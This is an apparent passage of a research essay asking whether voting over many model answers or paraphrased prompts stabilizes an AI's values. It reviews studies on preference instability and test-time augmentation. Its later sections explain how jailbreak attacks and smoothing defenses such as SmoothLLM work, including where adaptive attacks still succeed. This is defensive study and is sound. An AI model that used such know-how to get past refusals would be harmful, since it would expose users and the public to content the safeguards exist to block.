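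The result also depends on which statements count as premises. If the system instead voted on "if the request risks serious harm, refuse" and "refuse", it would accept the first, reject the second, and conclude that the request doesn't risk serious harm. Dietrich and List note that choosing the premises is easy when some questions clearly depend on others, but many sets of connected questions have no such order.

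Conclusion-based voting counts only the verdicts, as self-consistency does, so the chatbot in the example helps. This keeps the most common verdict, but the answers that support it don't agree on a reason. The model would help under wording B because it rejects the rule, and under wording C because it sees no serious harm. The system could send the user either reply. Each would be coherent but would rely on a claim that two of the three sets of answers reject.

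### A cycle among three options

Ranking several options can cause a similar problem. Suppose a user asks the chatbot to reproduce the novel's opening pages. The chatbot could refuse, summarize them or copy them out, and its ranking of these options depends on the wording.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | Refuse | Summarize | Copy out |
| Wording B | Summarize | Copy out | Refuse |
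| Wording C | Copy out | Refuse | Summarize |

The third ranking might reflect a view that the chatbot should do the task properly or not at all. Two of the three rankings put refusing above summarizing, two put summarizing above copying, and two put copying above refusing, so the majority preference runs in a circle. Condorcet also discovered such cycles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains how closely they resemble the discursive dilemma.

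If the system compares two options and then compares the winner with the remaining option, the remaining option always wins. For example, refusing beats summarizing and then loses to copying. Averaging the ranks can't produce a cycle, but here all three options tie with an average rank of 2.

Under the utility model, a large vote can't produce such cycles, because the option with the higher mean utility wins every comparison and the means have a fixed order. A cycle that persists over many samples would therefore be evidence that the model's choices don't come from a single set of utilities plus noise.

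### Is there a value behind the answers?

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested whether models keep the same preferences when the task around a question changes. Five models chose between pairs of options while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no stated task. In one experiment, they chose between countries on questions such as which had better "vibes" and which was more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. About one comparison in twenty would reach significance by chance, so paraphrasing and temperature had little or no detectable effect.

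In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals and AI systems. The broad ranking stayed similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and some of these changes involved serious trade-offs. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three settings.

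A vote across the five settings would rank preventing the death higher in every region. This vote may correct a distortion caused by the essay task if the model has one underlying preference, but otherwise it hides a preference the model expresses whenever it writes school essays. Trhlik and colleagues favor the view that there is no single underlying preference, and describe a model's preferences as a family of stances, one for each context.

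Removing the context doesn't reveal a true preference either. With no stated task, all five models leaned further towards the richer countries of the Global North than they did on average across the five settings. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values inferred from short answers and those inferred from long ones. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that most models split money equally in allocation games, but that hiding the social context reliably moved them towards maximizing their own payoff.

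These results don't rule out an underlying preference. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes what a model prefers or only its guess about what the user expects. Ajayi and colleagues also found a real trend in the choices, even though they were incoherent. A statistical model that used an option's position on its ladder could usually predict choices they had held back. It scored 0.92, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 after they shuffled the positions.

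Economists have had the same dispute about people. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which students priced a coffee mug. Students who already had the mug would sell it for a median of $7.12. Students who could choose between the mug and money valued it at only $3.12, although both groups were choosing between the same final outcomes. The difference looks irrational, but that doesn't tell us which price is wrong, and we have no more reason to treat the midpoint, $5.12, as the true value.

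Infante and colleagues criticize economists who treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person "really" prefers. They argue that this assumes a rational agent hidden inside the person without explaining how that agent thinks. They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more for identical electricity. But borderline moral questions often lack a standard as clear as price. The same objection applies to averaging a model's answers over framings to find its true values.

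There is often more than one way to become consistent. In the discursive dilemma, a system can restore consistency by giving up the judgment about harm, the rule or the verdict. This is a problem for the possible reply that no hidden agent is needed because a person's true preferences are those they would have if they were consistent.

Observing more behavior won't by itself settle whether the aggregated model still has the same values. The forum post *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* describes an earlier result that nobody can deduce the goals of a possibly irrational agent from its behavior without further assumptions. The title of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) indicates that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough. A model that refuses 60 percent of the time might aim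 to refuse and fail 40 percent of the time, aim to help and fail 60 percent of the time, or have no settled aim.

The post also reports an objection from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that it would be ridiculous to suppose Garry Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake when he beat the computer Deep Blue in a 1997 chess game. The post accepts this, but we know what chess players want before we watch them play, and we know much less about what a model "wants" when it faces a borderline request. Evidence from inside the model could help. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether language models have beliefs and desires by examining their internal representations as well as their dispositions to act.

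If a model has underlying preferences and reports them with noise, a vote over many answers can express those preferences more reliably than a single answer without changing them, provided the framings don't push the answers too far in one direction. The vote still doesn't show how strong the preferences are. If the model's values are just the pattern of its answers across contexts, combining answers from different contexts changes those values, even if the weights and the overall mean stay the same. To preserve the pattern, a system would have to combine answers only within each context and report how often each answer occurred.

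On both accounts, a vote across contexts can keep the model's ordering of broad priorities that hold across tasks, such as preferring saved lives to small sums of money. The accounts disagree about finer trade-offs, such as AI self-modification against a human death, where the ranking depends on the task and a vote would change the model's answers most.

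## Which rewordings should be aggregated over?

The rule for rewording a question determines what aggregation converges to. As before, let *h*(*q*) be the model's average answer to the exact text *q*. Averaging many samples gives the mean response *m*(*x*), which is the average of *h* over the perturbed queries. A user who sends the original question *x* gets *h*(*x*) on average. The two are equal only if

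E[*h*(*Q*)] = *h*(*x*),

which means that rewordings that raise the score must offset those that lower it. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, describes this as an implicit assumption of test-time augmentation. Voting needs less, since the perturbed queries only have to leave the same kind of answer in the lead.

When the condition fails, the perturbations add a bias of *m*(*x*) − *h*(*x*), and extra samples don't reduce it. The bias can help. In the example of the novel, if the book is in copyright, an even mix of the blunt and polite wordings raises the polite user's refusal rate from 0.5 to 0.7, which is closer to the right answer, but lowers the blunt user's from 0.9 to 0.7, which is further from it.

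Theory does not guarantee that averaging over rewordings beats using the original wording alone. Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, proves that the squared error of an averaged answer never exceeds the average squared error of the answers that went into it. In the introduction, Kimura calls this average "the average error of an original model", but the proof covers answers to the altered inputs, not the answer to the unaltered input alone. Suppose the model should always refuse a request, and it refuses the original wording 90 percent of the time and two paraphrases 50 and 40 percent of the time. The squared errors of these rates are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.36, which average 0.207. The averaged refusal rate is 60 percent, and its squared error is 0.16, which is lower than 0.207 but sixteen times the squared error for the original wording alone.

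The difference of 0.047 is the variance of the three rates, since error is squared bias plus variance. A rewording that produces unusual answers increases the variance, but if those answers are unusual because they are wrong, it also increases the average error.

### Paraphrases, typos and repetition

Kozodoi and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers. They took 400 examples from each of six benchmarks: exam questions in English, exam questions in 14 other languages, questions about images, expert-level questions, mathematics problems, and film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a mid-tier model, answered each one several times at temperature 0.75, and they chose the final answer by majority vote.

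| What varies between calls | Gain over a single call, in percentage points | Questions on which the answers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sampling (self-consistency) | 0.92 | 22.8% |
| Spelling (character noise) | 1.25 | 37.8% |
| Wording (paraphrases) | 1.80 | 27.4% |

Kozodoi and colleagues used separate questions to choose the best number of answers per question (two, four or six) for each method and benchmark. The gains therefore compare the methods near their best, while the disagreement rates compare them at exactly four answers. Paraphrasing needs one extra call to write the rewordings. It beat self-consistency on five of the six benchmarks, and the average difference was statistically significant. The difference between character noise and self-consistency was not statistically significant.

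Typos produced the most disagreement but not the largest gain. On the mathematics problems, answers disagreed 38.0 percent of the time with typos, compared with 8.3 percent for paraphrases and 7.4 percent for repetition. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that disagreement helps a vote only when the perturbation preserves the meaning. Altering the question and its image together gave 65.1 percent accuracy, lower than the 66.1 percent from a single call.

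One of the paper's examples, an economics question made up of the words "Tariffs and quotas" and four possible endings, shows how a paraphrase can help. Haiku picked a wrong ending for the original question. Two of four paraphrases asked specifically about sales within the country, and Haiku answered those two correctly. (The paper reports a 3–2 vote for the right answer, but the predictions it lists add up to 3–2 for the wrong one.) Those paraphrases narrowed the question, since one of the four endings was about prices. Narrowing is useful when there is an answer key, but a rewriter that narrows an ambiguous moral question decides part of that question before the model answers it.

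The gains also shrank as the models got stronger. On the multilingual questions, paraphrasing added 2.75 points for Haiku, 2.00 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.25 for Claude 4.5 Opus, which is one question in 400. Typos lowered Opus's score by 1.25 points. Current frontier models are stronger than any of these, so they may gain even less.

None of this measures values. Kozodoi and colleagues could tell useful disagreement from damage because each question had a correct answer. If paraphrases split a model's verdicts on a moral dilemma, we can't tell from the split alone whether the paraphrases exposed a real ambiguity or garbled the case.

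### When the perturbations introduce the error

Earlier work on image recognition found that perturbations can turn right answers wrong. When Shanmugam and colleagues averaged one ImageNet classifier's predictions over 30 altered copies of each picture, a little over a third of the labels that changed were wrong afterward. Cropping favored small or off-center objects, so one picture's label changed from "palace" to "dome".

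In a collection of flower photographs, the same crops helped the classifier recognize roses, because the texture of the petals survived, but made it worse at recognizing bougainvilleas, because their distinguishing white stamen often fell outside the crop. Shanmugam and colleagues therefore learned a separate weight for each alteration from labeled pictures. Using this method for value questions would require someone to supply the labels first.

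Medeiros found much larger losses in April 2026. The study tested four classifiers on three sets of medical images, averaging over 50 randomly altered copies of each image. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the worst case, a network called ResNet-18 fell from 87.0 to 55.4 percent on slides of colorectal tissue, a loss of 31.6 points. With one altered copy in place of the original, the same network lost about 43 points, so averaging recovered some of the loss, but most of it was bias.

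The size of these losses probably doesn't carry over to text. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels, so a slight rotation changes much of the picture. The two networks that usually had the largest losses used batch normalization, which rescales signals using averages stored during training, and the altered images didn't match those averages. Language models generally don't use it. Medeiros also trained on unaltered images, whereas Shanmugam and colleagues used networks trained with flips and crops, and found a net gain in nearly every case. By analogy, ordinary paraphrases should be safer for a language model than strange or badly garbled text, because its training data contain many ways of saying the same thing.

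Adding the original image to the average helped when there were few altered copies. With one altered copy, it reduced ResNet-18's loss on blood-cell images from 21.1 points to 2.6. The benefit faded with ten or more copies, because the original was then only a small part of the average. A designer could instead give the original a fixed weight *w*, so that the output is

*w* · *h*(*x*) + (1 − *w*) · *m*(*x*).

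This limits the bias but keeps some of the instability. If *w* is 0.5 and the mean response is 0.7, the blunt request for the novel gets a refusal score of 0.8 and the polite one gets 0.6, so the difference between the two users' scores falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

### What a rewriter can do to a moral question

The easiest way to produce paraphrases is to have a language model write them. Three studies of model-written text suggest how this could go wrong for value questions. None of them tested aggregation or moral verdicts, so applying their findings to values is an inference.

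A rewriter can soften a request. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase sentences containing slurs and slang, without telling it to tone them down. Linguists then rated the originals and the paraphrases without knowing which were which. Only 15.6 percent of the sentences in the most offensive category stayed there, and about half became merely informal. Of the sentences rated derogatory, 58.9 percent became informal or polite. A rewriter might similarly change a request for help writing an abusive message to a former partner into a request for help writing a "firm" one. The answering model would help more often with the paraphrases than with the original, and voting over its answers would make it help reliably. The effect could be smaller for requests that are harmful but politely worded, which Ferrara and colleagues did not study.

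A rewriter can also introduce its own bias. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with a human expert's feedback, and asked for various kinds of revision. Students' own revisions shifted the essays slightly and in varied directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and in a common direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. In one case, Claude Haiku was asked only to correct the grammar of an essay arguing that the cars' perks didn't outweigh the cons, but it reversed the claim to say that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits.

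Abdulhai and colleagues measured the shifts with numerical representations of the text, which reflect style as well as meaning, and expert feedback calls for more changes than an instruction to paraphrase does. But the shifts' common direction matters for aggregation, because averaging removes only changes that cancel out. A separate rewriting model adds its own leanings to the result, while a model that rewrites its own questions applies its leanings twice, in the framing and in the answer. Kozodoi and colleagues found that Haiku did about as well with its own paraphrases as with those of stronger models, but they measured only accuracy.

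Lastly, a rewriter can change a fact, and an automatic check may miss it. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly". Another model then rewrote the rest of the passage and kept the altered sentence word for word. Four models judged whether the rewritten passage preserved the original meaning. The table shows how often they wrongly approved it.

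| Judge | Planted change alone | Same change inside a full rewrite | Same rewrite, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The judges' checklist covered facts, qualifications, negation, certainty, frequency, scope and causal claims. DeepSeek approved one rewrite without the checklist, calling the change a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", but rejected the same rewrite when given the checklist.

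The planted changes were deliberately clear, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary paraphrases alter meaning. But in a separate review of 24 rewrites, 20 showed a possible shift in meaning beyond the planted one, even though the rewriter was told to keep every claim and qualification. The checklist may also reject good paraphrases. GLM, using the checklist, rejected 8 of 77 versions that differed from the original only in a heading.

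### Working through one request

Suppose a user writes: "My mother has dementia and often sends money to scammers. While she was still well, she asked me to watch her email for this. How do I set up her account so that I can read her messages?" The system has to choose between helping and refusing.

Kaliutau suggests testing a rewording by looking for a situation that the original allows and the new version rules out. For a moral question, it makes sense to apply the test in both directions and to ask whether the situation could affect the verdict. For example, a paraphrase that drops the mother's earlier request allows secret surveillance, which the original rules out.

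| Change | Example | Should the verdict stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "often" becomes "frequently" | Yes |
| Loaded synonym | "watch" becomes "spy on" | Not necessarily, because it suggests secrecy |
| Option order | "refuse or help" instead of "help or refuse" | Yes |
| Narrator, same facts | "A woman's son wants to know how to..." | Yes, if the user is a son |
| Narrator, new speaker | The mother asks how to share her account | Not necessarily, because she is now giving consent herself |
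| Language | A faithful Spanish translation | Yes, unless it implies a country with different privacy law |
| Stated purpose | "...to find out who is in her will" | Not necessarily, because the reason for reading her email has changed |

Option order is the easiest change to handle because a system can use both orders equally often. If a model always picks the second option, balancing the orders gives an even split, which correctly indicates that its answers reflect no preference between the options themselves.

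Whether to aggregate over narrators is harder to decide. Retelling Reddit posts from another viewpoint flipped 24.3 percent of verdicts, even though the facts were meant to stay fixed. Averaging over narrators is reasonable if each version keeps the same people, consent and motives. Averaging the son's request with one from his mother would be a mistake, since they are different requests.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly distinguish edits that preserve a dilemma from cues that add to it. A remark that the other person has "done this kind of thing before" is evidence, and a model may be right to change its verdict. Other cues add almost no evidence but can still change the verdict. In one post, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, given her history of anxiety. When the researchers replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong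 here," three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. Across the whole collection, self-defense of this kind raised blame of the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Paraphrases shouldn't add it, because averaging would preserve that shift.

Deciding which changes are irrelevant is a moral judgment. Most people would probably want the same verdict if "my mother" became "my father", and averaging over both versions would enforce that. They would disagree more about whether the verdict should stay the same if "my mother" became "my teenage daughter", since people differ about how much privacy a teenager should have. A designer who includes that change in the perturbation distribution is treating it as irrelevant, so the aggregated answer will reflect the designer's values as well as the model's.

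Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, show how to test for irrelevance without an answer key. They built 1,000 short moral cases and added distractions, which were an unrelated story, irrelevant details, or an unrelated chat history. Software accepted a version with added details only if the proportion of moral vocabulary had fallen. In a sample of 30 cases, two experts almost always agreed that the additions were irrelevant. Eight models then listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the distractions. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed similar.

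This suggests that current models can ignore a lot of irrelevant detail. But the test measures stability, so a model that overlooks the same feature every time would pass. It also compares lists of features, and two similar lists can lead to different verdicts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Guyot, 2025) compared models with people and found that several models were significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant features from irrelevant detail. The two results are compatible, because a model can consistently miss features that people notice.

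A designer can also measure the bias directly, by comparing the refusal rate for the original text with the rate for each type of rewording. This takes more calls than a typical vote. When the refusal rate is near 0.7, each version needs roughly 170 answers for a difference of 0.1 to be about two standard errors. A difference also doesn't show which version is unusual, and it may be the user's own. Finding one is still a reason to read the paraphrases before pooling the answers.

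### Opinion fuzzing

*Opinion Fuzzing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends putting a question to several models and asking each to answer as various personas, such as a domain expert, a skeptic or a "leftist", as well as wording the question in 4 to 20 ways. The aim is both to average the answers and to study how they vary. Comparing phrasings shows whether one loaded word is driving the result, and comparing models shows whether a judgment is peculiar to one developer's system.

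The main example in *Opinion Fuzzing* is a forecast of how much solar power the United States will have by 2030. It combines 20 phrasings, five models and four personas, for 400 queries. In the post's invented results, asking whether a target "is achievable" raises the estimated probability by about 12 points. The post estimates that 400 short queries cost between about $0.11 and $3.80, depending on the model. It recommends the method for high-stakes judgments but not for quick checks or plain facts.

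Its evidence comes from forecasting contests. In one from late 2024, 76 percent of prize winners called a model repeatedly and took the median or mean of its answers. Forecasters can learn which ways of combining answers work because forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong, but moral verdicts don't offer the same feedback.

The post itself raises several objections. If no model knows the answer, the method may produce a narrow range around a wrong answer. Models share training data and methods, so their errors are less independent than they look. Simulated personas may not reproduce the disagreements of real experts.

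Averaging over five models doesn't make any one model's values more stable, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to keep a particular model's character. Personas also change the question from what the model would say to what, for example, a skeptic would say. Suppose a model refuses the request about the mother's email 80 percent of the time when it answers as a privacy lawyer and 20 percent of the time when it answers as a dementia nurse. The average then depends on how many of each persona the designer includes. Reporting the two rates separately would show the user that the verdict depends on how much weight privacy gets against protection from fraud, which an average would hide.

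## Does aggregation make safety behaviour more reliable in experiments?

Voting alone has produced small gains on safety questions, but these were exam-style questions about law and medicine, which test knowledge more than values. Defenses that combine voting with altered prompts have produced large gains in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out a harmful answer that the model would normally refuse. These gains are harder to interpret, because altering the attacker's prompt may be enough to ruin the attack, even without a vote.

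### Votes on legal questions

*SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on 20 models. The benchmark has 24,860 multiple-choice questions based on the law of mainland China and Hong Kong, on topics from national security to animal welfare. A model's score is the share of questions on which it picks the lawful option, and a refusal gets no credit. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model knows the law, not whether it would refuse to help someone break it.

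Voting raised the average score of 18 of the 20 models. GPT-4o gained 0.8 points and Llama 3.1 70B gained 2.4. Vicuna-7B, whose repeated answers varied the most, had the largest gain, including 6.3 points on questions about employment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always gave the same answer when asked again, and its score hardly changed. Vicuna-13B, the least accurate model, lost 0.6 points.

Most of these results fit the arithmetic of voting. If a model always gives the same answer, voting can't change it. Vicuna-7B could improve even though it was right only 43 percent of the time, because when there are several options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes.

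Cao and colleagues' own figures don't support their explanation for Vicuna-13B's loss, which is that the model has low accuracy and high variance. The loss looks like the other half of the theory, in which voting makes a weak model worse. But at least three of Vicuna-13B's five answers were right on 35.9 percent of the questions, so a vote over those five would have been right on all of these. Single answers were right only 30.7 percent of the time, so voting should have gained at least five points. GPT-4o's figures have the same problem. At least three of its five answers were right on 82.8 percent of questions, yet it scored 81.2 percent after voting. Either the votes used different answers or one set of figures is wrong.

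The strongest models in the test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. If current frontier models vary as little on legal questions as they do on moral ones, a vote would change few of their answers.

### Votes on medical questions

An accuracy score treats harmless and dangerous wrong answers alike. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. A radiologist labeled every option in 200 multiple-choice radiology questions before any model answered. An option was "high-risk" if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement. A stricter label, "unsafe", applied if the option directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation.

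Eight models answered each question once at temperature 0, then up to 20 times at temperature 0.7. The vote is the most common answer from the second round. The models did this under three conditions: without reference material, with articles retrieved from a radiology website, and with an expert's explanation that included one distracting sentence. Each cell below gives the percentage for the single answer, then for the vote.

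| | No reference material | Retrieved articles | Expert's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3 → 80.0 | 80.8 → 81.2 | 94.5 → 94.6 |
| High-risk errors | 9.4 → 9.1 | 7.4 → 6.9 | 2.8 → 2.8 |
| Unsafe answers | 1.1 → 1.1 | 1.1 → 1.1 | 0.3 → 0.2 |
| Overconfident errors | vote only: 6.9 | vote only: 4.8 | vote only: 2.2 |

Accuracy rose by less than a percentage point in every condition, and some of the gain came from the change in temperature. Without reference material, individual answers at temperature 0.7 were right 79.8 percent of the time, so voting itself added only 0.2 points. With the retrieved articles, voting added 0.8 points.

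The rate of unsafe answers did not change in two conditions and barely changed in the third. This is weak evidence that voting has no effect on that rate, because 1.1 percent of 200 questions is about two answers per model. The study could have detected only a very large increase.

Overconfident errors are wrong, risky answers that a model gives almost every time. With 20 answers, the threshold that Wind and colleagues chose requires at least 18 or 19 to agree, depending on the number of options. A single answer can't show consistency, so there is no pre-vote rate for comparison. Between 70 and 79 percent of the high-risk errors that remained after the vote were overconfident. More votes would be very unlikely to correct these errors, which helps to explain why voting achieved so little.

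The labels are partly a matter of judgment, and a second radiologist agreed with the first on only 60 percent of the high-risk ones. Both methods were scored against the same labels, so this disagreement affects the comparison between them less than it affects their error rates. Better information helped far more than extra votes. Across 34 models, a short expert explanation without the distracting sentence cut high-risk errors from 12.0 to 2.6 percent. That is a best case, since the expert knew the right answer when writing the explanation.

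### How a smoothing defense works

Neither of those studies involved an attacker. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing to defend against jailbreaks. It mainly targets attacks that add a string of nonsense characters, found by automated search, to a harmful request. The defense takes four steps.

1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly change a small percentage of the characters in each.
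2. Get the model's response to every copy.
3. Have a judge, usually another program, mark each response as harmful or not.
4. Take the majority verdict and return one of the responses that match it, chosen at random.

As in any vote over free-form replies, the outcome depends on how the judge sorts them.

Robey and colleagues derived a guarantee by assuming that an attack is "*k*-unstable", meaning that it fails exactly when at least *k* characters of the nonsense string change. One altered copy is then safe if the random changes hit at least *k* of those characters. Substituting the probability of this into the majority formula gives the probability that the defense works.

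Robey and colleagues ran the main tests on Vicuna and Llama 2, two open models from 2023. Without a defense, the best-known attack of this type succeeded 98 percent of the time on Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama 2. With randomly swapped characters and more than six copies, the attack's success rate fell below 1 percent on both models. The defense was less reliable against an attack that uses ordinary persuasive language. It halved that attack's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Robey and colleagues also optimized an attack against an approximation of the defense, and this attack did no better than the original.

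Random typos made ordinary answers worse. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies of each prompt with 5 percent of the characters changed, accuracy fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent for Llama 2 and from 77.4 to 71.9 percent for Vicuna. Robey and colleagues propose a fix that treats a prompt as an attack only if every altered copy draws a harmful response, and otherwise answers the original prompt. They report that this restores ordinary performance on one benchmark and keeps the protection. As described, though, the fix would answer the attacker's original prompt if even one copy drew a refusal, so it is hard to see how it protects against attacks.

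### A more realistic guarantee

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna declined gradually, with no sharp threshold, as they changed more characters in the attacks. On Llama 2, their fitted curve levels off at 1.3 percent for one kind of change and 4.3 percent for another. They therefore assume only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once *k* characters have changed.

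In the worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of which belong to the nonsense string, and the defense changes 24 characters. The example assumes that changing at least six characters of the string (*k* = 6) makes the attack fail with probability of at least 0.95 (ε = 0.05). At least six of the changes fall in the string about 98 percent of the time, so each altered copy is safe with probability of at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. By the majority formula, a vote over ten copies then lets the attack through less than once in 10,000 tries.

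That last step is too optimistic. Kumarappan and Mehrotra take ε from a curve fitted to the average over many attacks, but the formula is valid only if ε holds for each attack separately. If one attack in 20 survives every alteration and the other 19 never do, the average is still 5 percent, but no number of votes will stop the one that survives. The votes again fail together because of a shared cause, in this case the attack. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defense, and the experiments covered only models with 7 billion weights.

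### Rewriting the prompt instead of adding typos

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the damage that adding typos does to ordinary answers. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, they instead rewrite the prompt in ways that roughly keep its meaning. Their seven types of rewrite include correcting the spelling, paraphrasing, summarizing and translating into French. In the full version, a small separate network picks rewrites to suit each prompt, and the answering model's weights stay the same.

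They tested Vicuna-13B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on 50 harmful requests per attack. The table averages their results over the combinations of model and attack. "Ready-made" attacks targeted the undefended model, while "adaptive" attacks targeted the defended system. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the system's answers over an older model's when both responded to ordinary requests.

| Method | Success of ready-made attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Ordinary answers preferred |
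|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 88.0% | 54.0% | 90.0% |
| One answer, which the model then checks for harm | 13.8% | 34.8% | 72.0% |
| One answer to one paraphrase | 28.0% | 41.6% | 78.0% |
| Vote, random character swaps (SmoothLLM) | 27.0% | 34.4% | 68.1% |
| Vote, spelling corrections | 34.5% | 48.8% | 83.7% |
| Vote, paraphrases | 27.0% | 40.8% | 79.3% |
| Vote, summaries | 15.3% | 26.4% | 73.4% |
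| Vote, rewrites chosen for each prompt | 12.5% | 23.2% | 85.5% |

Choosing the rewrite for each prompt gave the best protection in the table and reduced the quality of ordinary answers the least. The comparison is somewhat biased in its favor, because Ji and colleagues trained the network on other examples of two of the three attacks and on prompts from one of their two tests of ordinary performance. It beat the alternatives, but attackers who adapted to the defense, or who used persuasion instead of nonsense characters, still got harmful answers in a substantial share of attempts.

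Checking a single answer for harm stopped more of the ready-made attacks than voting over the answers to paraphrased or misspelled prompts did. The comparison is fair because a smoothing defense already needs a judge for every response. However, the single check also blocked more ordinary answers than most of the rewriting methods did.

### Newer models and later evaluations

Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are far behind current models, so the success rates in the table are a poor guide to how often an attack would work today. Later studies use newer models but often change the method too. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide random parts of the user's prompt and take a vote on whether the model refuses. On Llama 3, this cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2 to 1.2 percent. Usefulness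 on ordinary requests stayed at 94.1 percent, compared with 74.3 percent for defenses that change characters in the prompt.

However, Cheng and colleagues also retrained the model to recognize harmful requests from fragments, so the result doesn't show what aggregation can do with fixed weights. Their certificate is also too lenient as printed. It accepts any majority once half of the masked copies contain none of the attacker's words, but the attacker could still influence the other half of the votes, which is enough to overturn any majority short of unanimity.

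*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) reports that its new smoothing method does significantly better than SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing against attacks aimed directly at each defended system. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audits the assumption behind each of six defenses, including SmoothLLM. It classes some of them as guarantees with a precondition that a tester can check, and others as empirical claims whose assumptions are only implicit.

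### Does the vote or the rewriting stop the attack?

A smoothing defense could succeed for two reasons. The model might already refuse the attacker's prompt more often than not, so that voting removes the lapses. Or the perturbation might destroy the adversarial text, leaving an ordinary harmful request that the model reliably refuses. Only the first would be evidence that aggregation stabilizes values, because in the second the model's response to the ordinary request was already stable.

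The results of Ji and colleagues allow a rough test, because they include both a single paraphrase and a vote over paraphrases.

| Ready-made attacks that succeed | One answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt unaltered | 88% | no figure |
| Prompt paraphrased | 28% | 27% |

A single paraphrase lowered the average attack success rate by 60 percentage points, and voting across several paraphrases lowered it by one more. The comparison is imperfect because a second model wrote the single paraphrase, while the answering model wrote the paraphrases for the vote. Some results also differed greatly from the averages. On Llama 2, for example, the persuasive attack succeeded 30 percent of the time against the single paraphrase and 48 percent against the vote. Still, voting added little on average against adaptive attacks, which succeeded 41.6 percent of the time with one paraphrase and 40.8 percent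 with the vote.

The type of rewrite made a much larger difference. With voting used in both cases, ready-made attacks succeeded 34.5 percent of the time after spelling corrections and 15.3 percent after summaries. The network that picked rewrites tended to choose summaries and reformatting for attack prompts, and lighter edits for ordinary ones. Ji and colleagues point out that a summary can remove the fictional story an attacker wraps around a request. A summary could also remove a detail that makes a request acceptable.

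Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024) offer similar evidence in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*. They add noise to the embeddings and let ten noisy copies vote on each of the first 20 tokens of the reply, since a reply that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. They report a better balance between safety and usefulness than SmoothLLM achieved on Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 7B. The balance was generally worse when they kept the token vote but replaced the embedding noise with random character changes, so the kind of noise mattered too.

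Voting accounts for some of SmoothLLM's protection. When Robey and colleagues tested it on Vicuna with two copies of each prompt and a tenth of the characters swapped, attacks succeeded 13.9 percent of the time. A tie counts as safe, so an attack succeeded only if both copies drew a harmful response, which means that at least 13.9 percent of single altered copies must have drawn one. With more than six copies, the success rate was below 1 percent. The size of the vote's contribution is uncertain, because another test in the same paper, which altered only the nonsense string, puts the success rate without a vote below 1 percent for at least one kind of change. The vote could help only because the swapped characters had already made most responses safe. The unaltered attack succeeded on 98 percent of prompts, and a vote over repeated answers to those prompts would probably have produced harmful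 answers just as often.

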